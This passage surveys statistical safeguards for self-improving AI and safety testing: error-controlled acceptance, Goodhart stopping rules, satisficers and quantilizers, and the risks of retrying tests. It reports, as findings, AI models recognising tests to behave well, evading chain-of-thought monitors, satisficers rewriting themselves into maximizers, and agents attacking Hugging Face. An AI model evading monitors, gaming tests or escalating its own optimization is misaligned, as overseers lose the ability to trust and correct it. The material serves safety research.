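In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was useful. Their version replaces the proof with a statistical test on new data. To keep the chance of a false acceptance at or below δ, test number k can use an error level of δ/[k(k + 1)], because these levels add up to at most δ however long the run lasts.

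They point out that controlling errors doesn't ensure that the test will detect improvements. For a simple test of a true gain μ, with error level α and miss rate β, it is enough to have

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

With δ at 5% and a miss rate of 20%, detecting a 5-point gain would take about 8,100 items on the first test and 13,100 on the tenth. This formula allows for the largest possible variance. If two versions disagree on 20% of items, a test based on those disagreements would need roughly 630 items the first time and 1,400 the tenth.

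Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several rules on newer models with 200 validation items. Their own method, TRUST, accepts more risk. It tests whether a candidate is less than 10 points worse than the incumbent, instead of whether it is better. It aims to keep the expected share of accepted changes that lose 10 points or more below 30%. This guarantee assumes that a chosen correction is large enough to cover the effect of reusing items. These are averages over six combinations of model and task, with five runs of 30 rounds in each:

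| Rule | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that did not help | Helpful candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14% |
| Whole-run limit (Wu and colleagues' method) | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |

The last row shows the better of two versions; the other accepted no changes. PACE finished above greedy acceptance in two of the six settings, and TRUST did so in four. TRUST's average lead of 1.2 points is slightly larger than its standard error, as estimated from the variation between runs. Greedy acceptance again finished close to the careful rules, even though nearly half of its accepted changes did not help.

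With thousands of items, a system can have a strict guarantee without losing performance. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model propose changes to a program that classifies forest cover, for 200 rounds with up to eight candidates each. Their method, REUSE, returns only the decision, never the scores. It divides a 5% error budget among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to each comparison, which extends the counting argument for one-bit feedback. With 2,000 evaluation items and 30 runs per rule, the results were:

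| Rule | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Paired test at 5% each time | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5% split evenly over all possible tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

REUSE did much better than the even split, despite its stronger guarantee, probably because it allocates more of its error budget to early tests. Its first-round tests get about 50 times as much of the budget as those in the even split. By the tenth round, after one acceptance, they get about 240 times less. This suits a search that finds its largest gains early. With 10,000 items, greedy acceptance and REUSE both gained 7.19 points, although greedy acceptance made 71 false acceptances. Most of these must have been small or later corrected. Avoiding them made the system's history more trustworthy without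 making the final program more accurate.

### Checking the gain a loop reports

Hu and Tang also examined two widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA rewrites prompts after studying failures and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a set of instructions at the start and searches among them using the validation scores. The table compares the gains, in percentage points, on the validation set and on 600 held-out items.

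| Optimizer and starting prompt | Task | 16 validation items: measured, real | 256 validation items: measured, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 38.8, 19.2 | 15.9, 18.9 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8, 1.2 | 2.9, 1.2 |
| GEPA, already optimized | TREC | 25.0, 1.6 | 3.0, 0.8 |
| GEPA, already optimized | Banking77 | 25.0, 4.1 | 3.7, 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2, 5.8 | 12.1, 11.4 |
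| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0, −1.6 | 2.5, 0.1 |

A small validation set made the optimizers' internal scores far too optimistic, but it didn't always produce worse prompts. GEPA had the same number of evaluations with each set size, so a smaller set left more for trying new prompts, which may have offset the noisier choices. MIPROv2 considered nearly the same instructions with both sizes, and the larger set helped it choose a better one on TREC. GEPA's published results use separate test sets rather than these internal scores.

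Scoring only the starting version and the current one on a small held-out *audit set* gives a more accurate estimate of the gain. With 64 items, this takes 128 evaluations, about a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score candidates. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the gain reported by the loop was 10.8 points too high on average. The audit removed this bias and reduced the root-mean-square error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so one audit often can't show whether a run helped. With 128 items the error was 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

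## Limits on optimization set in advance when the score is imperfect

An audit on held-out items can't reveal a flaw in the proxy score itself, such as a script that accepts any answer containing the right number. HedgeTune, described earlier, handles such flaws with a sample of true scores. A developer who can't get enough true scores must instead assume something about how wrong the proxy score can be, what level is good enough, or which behaviour is already safe.

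### A bound on the proxy's error

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from geometry. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For every pair of state and action, one can calculate how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies form a list η, which makes each policy a point in a space. A reward function is a list R of the same length, and the policy's expected total reward is

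J(π) = η · R,

which multiplies each frequency by its reward and adds up the results.

The points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, the many-dimensional equivalent of a polygon. Since total reward is linear in η, each reward function has one direction through the polytope in which reward rises fastest. The proxy's error is the angle θ between its direction and the true reward's. When θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

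A two-dimensional example shows why true reward can rise and then fall. Suppose the policies fill a four-sided region, and the proxy points straight up, so a policy's proxy reward is its height. The true reward points 40° to the left or right of vertical, but the developer doesn't know which. Training starts inside the region and climbs one unit before it meets an edge that rises to the right at 60° from the horizontal. It follows this edge for one unit, turns onto an edge that rises at 20°, and reaches the highest point after one more unit.

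| Stretch of the path | Proxy gain | True gain if the true reward leans left | True gain if it leans right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight up | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Along the 60° edge | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Along the 20° edge | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0.87 |

On the last edge, the policy moves mostly to the right and only slightly up. If the true reward increases toward the left, the policy loses more by moving right than it gains by moving up.

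The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. If a step makes an angle α with the proxy's direction, the proxy gain per unit of movement is proportional to cos α. The true reward could lie up to θ further away, so the step could make an angle of α + θ with it. True reward can fall only if that angle exceeds 90°, which means that cos α is below sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop at the first policy π_i for which

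(J₁(π_{i+1}) − J₁(π_i)) / ‖η_{i+1} − η_i‖ < sin θ × ‖MR₁‖.

Here J₁ is the proxy reward, and MR₁ is the proxy's reward list projected onto the directions in which policies can actually move. (The pseudocode printed in the paper appears to reverse the inequality. The version here follows its Corollary 1.)

In the example, ‖MR₁‖ is 1 and sin 40° is 0.64, so training stops before the last edge. This avoids the fall if the true reward leans left, but gives up 0.87 of a possible 2.62, a third of the gain, if it leans right. The developer can't tell from the proxy which case holds, and the rule protects against the worse one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward when the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases along the path, as with steepest ascent.

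The guarantee holds only if the developer's value of θ is large enough. If she had assumed an error of at most 15°, the threshold would have been sin 15°, or 0.26, and training would have followed the last edge to the end. The result of choosing too small an angle can be as bad as having no rule. Too large an angle is safe but can give up improvement. At 70°, the threshold is 0.94, and training would stop at the first edge.

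The stopping threshold is strict even for a fairly good proxy. The cosine of the angle is much like a correlation between the two rewards. With a cosine of 0.9, the angle is about 26°, and training has to stop once the proxy gain per unit of movement drops below 44% of its maximum. With a cosine of 0.5, the threshold rises to 87%.

### What the rule cost

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common these falls are in small artificial environments, such as grids, decision trees and randomly generated networks of states. For each environment they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies increasingly far from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 runs. This never happened with the stopping rule, although 320 runs gave no result because of numerical errors.

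The average loss of true reward from stopping early was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. It was lowest in the random networks, where about half the runs lost almost nothing, and highest in grids with a "cliff" that the agent had to avoid. Some runs ended with more true reward because they stopped early. But about four fifths of the runs had no fall in true reward to prevent, so stopping early could only lower their reward or make no difference.

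Even in runs where there was a fall, the rule often sacrificed more performance than it saved. The researchers fitted a line to those runs, and it suggests a net benefit only if the fall was larger than about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies, although individual runs varied widely around the line. They recommend the method mainly when avoiding a fall is essential. That seems right, because a developer who cares about average performance would have done better in these experiments by optimizing the proxy to the end.

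These environments were also unusually favourable because the researchers had chosen the true reward and could calculate the angle θ. The researchers suggest that a developer could estimate θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements. But θ covers every kind of behaviour, including kinds that the sample may lack. Experts who checked the script on ordinary answers would find that it almost always agreed with them, and would infer a small angle. The rule also requires the frequencies η, which take a lot of work to estimate in a large environment, and the estimates are noisy. For a language model, where each state is all the text so far, any estimate would be very rough.

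If true evaluations are available but must be used sparingly, the same threshold can show when to get one. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that optimizes until the gain falls below the threshold, then gets a better proxy with a smaller error bound, and continues. They prove that it ends at the best policy for the true reward if the bound keeps shrinking towards zero. The later method HedgeTune needs no angle or map of policies, but it only chooses how strongly to select among sampled answers.

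### A level that is good enough

Satisficing, Simon's term for accepting an option that meets a set level, limits a search by ending it sooner. A developer who keeps the first candidate to score 75% will probably stop before finding an exploit that takes a long search to discover. But the target doesn't restrict how a candidate reaches it. A list of fifty numbers clears 75% as easily as honest answers do, and a developer who finds one early will keep it.

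The problem is worse for an agent that chooses its own means. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines a satisficer that accepts any plan expected to produce at least nine paperclips. It could stop once it was 90% sure of having made ten. But if it can rewrite its own code, it can also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. A maximizer does at least as well as a satisficer in the same position, and the satisficer's rule doesn't penalize a plan for exceeding the target. A simple rewrite may also be easier than a complicated plan to make the paperclips directly. Readers added that the agent could instead build a separate maximizer, which might keep running after the agent had met its own target.

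One reader described a game show in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. A coin toss decides whether the contestant gets eight paperclips or goes on to the next round, where it can accept nine or refuse and get ten. A satisficer with a target of nine would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its target. A maximizer would refuse, so it expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9. An agent that could commit to a whole plan before the toss wouldn't need the rewrite, but it would still act like a maximizer in this game.

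Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their criteria rule out plans such as becoming a maximizer. The argument shows only that becoming a maximizer is an acceptable plan for a satisficer. Other plans may also be acceptable, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which one the agent picks, which is still a serious gap in a safety measure.

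The effect of a target also depends on whether it applies to the expected number of paperclips or caps the utility function. One chance in 10^100 of making 10^101 paperclips gives an average of ten, so it meets a target of nine for the expected number. If utility stops rising at nine paperclips, the same gamble is almost worthless. But an agent that maximizes this capped utility can still always try to make success slightly more certain, for instance by counting its paperclips again.

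*Aspiration-based* designs change the goal so that exceeding a target counts as failure. In the simplest version, which Heitzig and colleagues introduce in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to the target. If the contestant's target is 8.75 paperclips, she can meet it by refusing the nine paperclips half of the time. Becoming a maximizer would give her an expected 9, which misses the target.

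This answers the argument that a maximizer always does at least as well, but it doesn't rule out extreme plans. An agent can reach an average of nine paperclips through a one-in-a-million chance of nine million, or by building something dangerous that produces the right average. A safe design would need further criteria for choosing among the plans that meet the target.

### Choosing the level

Setting the target requires some knowledge of what is achievable. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. It values each option at

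(share of past trials) × (observed success rate − target),

and takes the one with the highest value. If some option beats the target, this favours options that the agent has already tried often. If none does, the values are all negative, and the agent turns to options it has tried less.

Suppose two options succeed 70% and 60% of the time. With a target of 65%, only the better option qualifies, and the agent should settle on it. With a target of 80%, neither qualifies, and the agent never settles, however much data it collects. It keeps switching so that the two negative values stay about equal, which means giving the better option two thirds of its trials and the worse one a third. Shinriki and colleagues reduced this loss in simulations by adjusting the target as evidence came in. This helps the agent choose well, but the adjusted target is no longer an evidence threshold.

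### Satisficing in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes SITAlign, a method that guides a language model as it writes, maximizing one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. For each new token, SITAlign samples ten candidates and uses possible continuations to estimate how much of each reward the finished answer would earn. It then makes tokens with high estimates more likely, giving each secondary reward only as much weight as is needed to reach its threshold. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting behaviour.

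The researchers compared scores from a harmlessness reward model with GPT-4's judgements to show that a threshold could be enough. Scores ranged from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or above to be harmless. In the main test, with the same threshold, SITAlign's answers were at least as harmless as the starting model's for half of the prompts.

SITAlign's answers won or tied on helpfulness more often than those of a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards, by a margin of 22.3%. The other method did better on harmlessness, so the result shows a different trade-off rather than an overall improvement. Raising SITAlign's threshold made its answers somewhat more harmless and less helpful, with little further gain in harmlessness at the highest settings.

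*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* applies its threshold to the expected reward, so individual answers can fall below it. GPT-4 judged both the comparison used to justify the threshold and the final results, so any systematic error in its judgments would affect both. Most importantly for overoptimization, the method still maximizes the helpfulness score and can exploit errors in it. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

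### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits how much more likely optimization can make any action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would start from a distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the strategies that human traders use, and then proceed as follows:

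1. Rank the actions by the proxy, here profit.
2. Keep the top fraction q, measured by how often the trusted distribution produces them.
3. Choose at random among these, with the same relative probabilities as before.

With q = 1, it imitates the traders. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to strategies that traders sometimes use.

Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for the harm that the proxy overlooks, which is never negative. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

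Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a) / q = E_D[c] / q.

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, whatever the proxy has left out.

Suppose the profits of human strategies are normally distributed with a mean of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000. One strategy in 10,000 causes a crash that costs others $1 million, so the expected harm per strategy is $100.

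| Fraction q | Average profit | Largest possible expected harm | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5,000 | $100 | $4,900 |
| 10% | $22,500 | $1,000 | $21,500 |
| 2% | $29,200 | $5,000 | $24,200 |
| 1% | $31,700 | $10,000 | $21,700 |
| 0.1% | $38,700 | $100,000 | −$61,300 |

Average profit grows slowly as q shrinks, while the limit on harm grows in proportion to 1/q, so the guarantee is best at a moderate q, here between 2% and 3%. The last column shows the worst case, in which all the strategies that cause a crash are among the most profitable. If those strategies were spread evenly across profit levels, the expected harm would stay at $100.

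Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as under the starting model. With a tenfold limit, a quantilizer (q = 10%) picks answers that rank on average above 95% of the starting model's answers, compared with 91% for best-of-10. A limit on KL divergence doesn't prevent large increases in the probability of rare actions. If a policy raises one action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales down the rest, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but any harm from that action becomes 10,000 times as likely.

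*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better guarantee than the quantilizer when only the average hidden harm of the trusted distribution is known. If a strategy makes some action 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, all of the harm might come from that action, so the strategy has the same limit on average harm as the quantilizer. Among strategies with that limit, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows. A strategy that uses an action missing from the trusted distribution has no guarantee.

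### Where the quantilizer's bound fails

The proof assumes that the proxy omits only harms. If it can also omit benefits, a good average in the trusted distribution may include large harms offset by those benefits. The quantilizer could then keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. Carey shows that if the proxy can undervalue an action by up to b, the guaranteed value falls by a further b × (1 − q)/q. In the trading example, with q at 2% and b at $1,000, the reduction is $49,000, which turns a guarantee of $24,200 into a possible loss of $24,800. If there is no limit on undervaluation, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

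Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. Each one learned from the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

| Task | Flawed score | What the reinforcement learning agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
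| Play pinball | Game score, with no penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers got more true reward than the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks. On the hopping task, a quantilizer using the top 1% of demonstrations also did much better than imitation of all the demonstrations, while those using larger fractions gained little. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

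Only the pinball task met the conditions for the guarantee, yet quantilization had no clear advantage over imitation there. The guarantee doesn't ensure that quantilization beats imitation, and it assumes exact knowledge of the trusted distribution. Carey's agents had to learn from samples, and there were only 380 pinball demonstrations, so the top 1% was about four games. A small q therefore leaves little data to learn from, as well as weakening the bound. One participant in a comment thread in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

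Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. If an agent makes ten decisions in a row with q = 10% for each, any single choice becomes at most ten times as likely, but a particular sequence of ten choices can become 10^10 times as likely. A disaster that requires one such sequence and has a one-in-a-trillion chance under the trusted distribution could then have a one-in-a-hundred chance. Applying the quantilizer to whole plans avoids this if the developer has a trusted distribution of whole plans.

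A quantilizer cannot perform some tasks reliably while keeping a useful limit on harm. If people would produce a good enough solution only once in a billion attempts, finding it reliably requires a q of about one in a billion, which raises the limit on harm to a billion times the baseline.

### What the developer must know beforehand

| Limit | Knowledge required | If that knowledge is wrong |
|---|---|---|
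| Angle rule | An upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward | Too small an angle can remove all protection, and too large an angle stops training early |
| Satisficing | A proxy level that is adequate and that honest means can reach | Too low a target accepts poor results, and too high a target keeps the search going or favours exploits |
| Quantilizer | A distribution with little hidden harm on average, and a limit on how much the proxy undervalues actions | Hidden harm in the distribution can grow by a factor of 1/q |

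The proxy's scores don't provide this knowledge. The script gives 75% to both honest answers and lists of numbers, so a developer can't use it to learn what level honest work can reach. To find out, someone has to solve the problems properly and mark the answers by hand. An upper limit on the angle is harder to justify, because it has to cover behaviour that nobody has examined yet.

A safe baseline is often the easiest of the three to find, since many systems replace something that already has a known record. But the record has to be long enough to reveal rare harms. If the baseline causes an unnoticed harm once in 1,000 uses, a quantilizer with q = 2% could cause it once in 20 uses.

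## Thresholds for safety claims and the effect of repeated attempts

When a model fails a safety test, its developer can retrain or patch it and test again. Finding and fixing faults is the purpose of testing, so this is usually sensible. But each new version is another chance for an unsafe model to pass by luck. A developer who keeps trying until a version passes has selected the best-looking result, even if she set the threshold in advance.

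### Retrying until a version passes

Suppose an inadequate version passes 5% of the time, and a developer tries 20 such versions with independent results. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, as with twenty useless proposals under PACE. The chance is just over half after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. Versions of one model tend to fail the same cases, so the real figures are usually lower. Sequential tests don't solve this, because each retrained version is a new system.

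The probability that a passing version is adequate depends on how often retraining produces an adequate version. Suppose adequate versions pass 80% of the time and inadequate ones pass 5% of the time. If one version in five is adequate, then out of 100 versions, 16 adequate and 4 inadequate ones pass on average, so 80% of passing versions are adequate. If only one in fifty is adequate, about 1.6 adequate and 4.9 inadequate ones pass, so only about a quarter of passing versions are adequate.

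The earlier failures help show which case applies. The chance of fourteen failures in a row is 4% if one version in five is adequate, but 39% if one in fifty is. A pass on the fifteenth attempt is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the first, and anyone judging the result needs to know how many attempts came before it.

### Training on the test's own failures

Retraining becomes more misleading when the developer uses the failed test cases as training data. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of all cases, and a test of 200 cases finds ten failures. The developer trains the model until it handles those ten correctly. If it has learned nothing more general, it now passes the same test with no failures, although its true failure rate is still close to 5%. Its chance of passing 200 new cases without a failure would be about one in 29,000.

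Developers can also learn general lessons from failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole.

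OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is weak evidence that the safeguards would work in new situations, because OpenAI had used the same failures to design them. OpenAI also found that better results on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. That is stronger evidence because production includes new situations, although it comes from the developer.

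Keeping tests out of training takes deliberate effort. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company runs its evaluations throughout training and deployment and uses the results to plan training and launches. This is a sensible way to find problems early, but an evaluation that has guided training is no longer a held-out test at launch.

### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

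If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

So 300 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 30,000 support a claim that it is below 0.01%. Even the lower rate would allow 100 failures a day in a system with a million daily uses. Each failure during the test raises the number of trials required:

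| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Trials to support 1% | Trials to support 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 105,000 |

Before she starts, the developer has to choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. If she extends the test each time a failure occurs, she is looking at the data repeatedly and needs an anytime-valid bound.

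A small test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Its developer will probably see it fail the test, believe with some reason that the model is fine, and want to try again. A test of 1,950 cases that allows up to 12 failures has the same 5% chance of passing a model with a 1% failure rate, but passes the 0.5% model about 81% of the time. The larger test takes more work, but it removes much of the reason for retrying.

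### What the bound assumes

The 3/n rule requires independent trials. If 300 prompts are really 30 situations, each worded in ten ways, they may provide as little evidence as 30 independent trials, which would raise the bound from 1% to about 10%. The grader also has to recognise failures. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles.

The test cases must also resemble real use, because results can shift widely between settings. In a simple game from *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026), three AI agents each decide how much to contribute to a shared target, and a rule determines who is eliminated if they fall short. A rule that eliminated the richest agent was the safest of five when Gemini 3 Pro played, with 9% of agents eliminated on average. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played, it was the least safe, with 58% eliminated. The game is artificial, but a developer who had certified the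 rule using Gemini 3 Pro would have been badly wrong about Claude Haiku 4.5.

The model must also behave the same way in tests as it does in ordinary use. If it recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, only 60 of 300 trials provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 5%. If it recognises every test, clean trials provide no such evidence, however many are run.

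The developer can look for signs of such behaviour, but can't assume that the tests would show it. OpenAI found that models in the class of its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is reassuring only if the models behave the same way outside evaluations.

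### Allowing for several attempts

The simplest repair is to divide the permitted error among the attempts. A developer who wants at most a 5% chance of a false pass across 20 attempts can give each one 0.25%. For a limit of 1% on the failure rate, each test then needs

ln(1/0.0025) / 0.01 ≈ 600

clean trials, instead of 300. Allowing twenty attempts thus only doubles the size of each test. If the developer doesn't want to limit the attempts, she can use the shrinking error levels that Wu and colleagues proposed for self-modifying systems, which call for about 370 clean trials on the first attempt and 900 on the twentieth. Either way, she needs fresh cases each time if earlier results have influenced the new version. A stricter test also rejects more good models: one with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes 300 trials cleanly 74% of the time, but 600 only 55% of the time.

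If the developer has a list of candidates before testing, she can instead test them in a fixed order, using the full 5% level for each and stopping at the first that fails. A false pass can occur only if the first inadequate candidate on the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance, so she doesn't need to divide the 5% among the candidates. Retrying until a candidate passes, by contrast, continues after failures.

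Both methods can form part of *Learn-then-Test*, a framework for choosing a model's settings with a statistical guarantee. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, apply it to settings that developers can change without retraining, such as the threshold of a safety filter. It works as follows:

1. Fix a list of settings, a measure of loss and the highest acceptable average loss α.
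2. For each setting λ, take as the null hypothesis that its true average loss R(λ) is above α.
3. Use calibration data to calculate how surprising the results would be if that hypothesis were true.
4. Apply a procedure for multiple tests that limits the chance of certifying any inadequate setting to δ.
5. Choose freely among the certified settings.

In the last step, the developer can choose the most useful certified setting because the guarantee covers all the certified settings together. Suppose a filter must let through at most 5% of harmful requests. The table shows invented results for five settings on the same 1,000 harmful requests. The p-value is the chance of seeing that few failures or fewer if the true failure rate were exactly 5%.

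| Ordinary requests blocked | Harmful requests let through | p-value | Fixed order, 5% level | Error divided by five, 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | Below 0.001 | Certified | Certified |
| 8% | 27 | Below 0.001 | Certified | Certified |
| 6% | 36 | 0.02 | Certified | Not certified |
| 4% | 41 | 0.11 | Fails, so testing stops | Not certified |
| 2% | 52 | 0.65 | Not tested | Not certified |

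A developer who looked only at the observed rates would choose the fourth setting, which let through 4.1% of the harmful requests and blocks few ordinary ones. But the evidence that its true rate is below 5% is too weak to certify it. Testing the settings in a fixed order lets her certify the third, which blocks 6% of ordinary requests, while dividing the allowed error among the settings would leave her with one that blocks 8%. The order affects only how many settings she can certify, so choosing it poorly can leave her with a less useful setting but doesn't weaken the safety guarantee.

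Farzaneh and Simeone extend the framework to several requirements at once, to rare large losses, and to sequential testing with e-processes, which reduces the number of labels needed. They illustrate it with image classification, wireless scheduling and prompt engineering. The guarantee applies only to a list of candidates fixed before testing. If every setting fails and the developer retrains the model in response, the retrained model is a new candidate. She must test it on new data, using error budget left over from the first round if she wants the limit to cover both rounds.

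### Auditing with chosen cases

Safety testers rarely draw cases at random. When they find a weakness, they look for similar ones, and they often decide when to stop as they go. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that practitioners often use only 10 to 50 cases. Because the testers looked for difficult cases on purpose, their results can't be used to estimate a model's average performance, but the results can still support a claim about whether the model has a weak spot.

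Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as a group of cases that makes up at least a share ε of all use, and on which the model's average score is below a required level q. The *model's null hypothesis* is that no such group exists. The auditor bets against it by choosing a group, drawing a random case from it and scoring the answer. Her wealth changes by a factor of

P(result if accuracy is q − δ) / P(result if accuracy is q),

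where δ is a gap she chooses beforehand. With q at 90% and δ at 20 points, a correct answer multiplies her wealth by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3. If every group really meets the 90% level, no choice of groups gives her a favourable bet, even after she has seen all the earlier results. As in the earlier betting tests, a wealth of 20 rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level. Six wrong answers among 20 cases would be enough to reach it.

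Rejecting the model's null hypothesis shows that a failure mode exists, but failing to reject it doesn't show that the model is safe, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test the *auditor's null hypothesis*, that within a set budget of cases she will find groups below the required level and keep choosing them. Rejecting this second hypothesis means that the model has passed this particular audit.

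They prove that the two tests become exact opposites as the budget grows, provided the auditor's strategy always finds a failure mode eventually if one exists. A pass shows that the model is robust only under these conditions. In their experiments, the tests kept the promised error rate and outperformed methods that fixed the sampling in advance, sometimes reaching a conclusion after 20 cases. A good search is still necessary, and they warn against claiming general robustness after a weak audit. The guarantee also excludes groups smaller than ε, which matters when the worst failures are rare.

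### What developers specify in advance

Most published safety thresholds concern what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of capability, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as meaning that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as meaning that it could open new ones. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development.

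A low score is the reassuring result for these thresholds, so a developer can get a false pass by testing the model badly. Accordingly, one of the nine elements in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities. Others are conditions for halting development and a timetable for evaluations. None of the nine is a limit on the number of attempts or a rule that a model must face new tests after failing.

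Evidence that safeguards are adequate is harder to reduce to a threshold. Some developers have turned to the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Anthropic wrote in a set of safety case sketches that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, but that a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible.

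OpenAI published guidelines for training frontier models in September 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. They recommend that developers measure how often models recognise tests, set thresholds that block progress, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and use a monitor that can pause a run automatically.

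In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists further parts of the guidelines, including written dissents, checks against earlier incidents and approval by senior leaders. He welcomes them but doubts that they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. These are mostly good procedures for reaching a decision, but they provide less guidance on how strong the evidence must be or how a failed attempt should affect the next one.

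*OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, August 2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it was holding back its largest planned run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI strengthened its alignment thresholds during the pause and restarted the run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Raising a threshold after a failure doesn't make a false pass more likely, as lowering it would. But the quoted statement doesn't set an evidence threshold, because it doesn't specify how much more evidence is needed.

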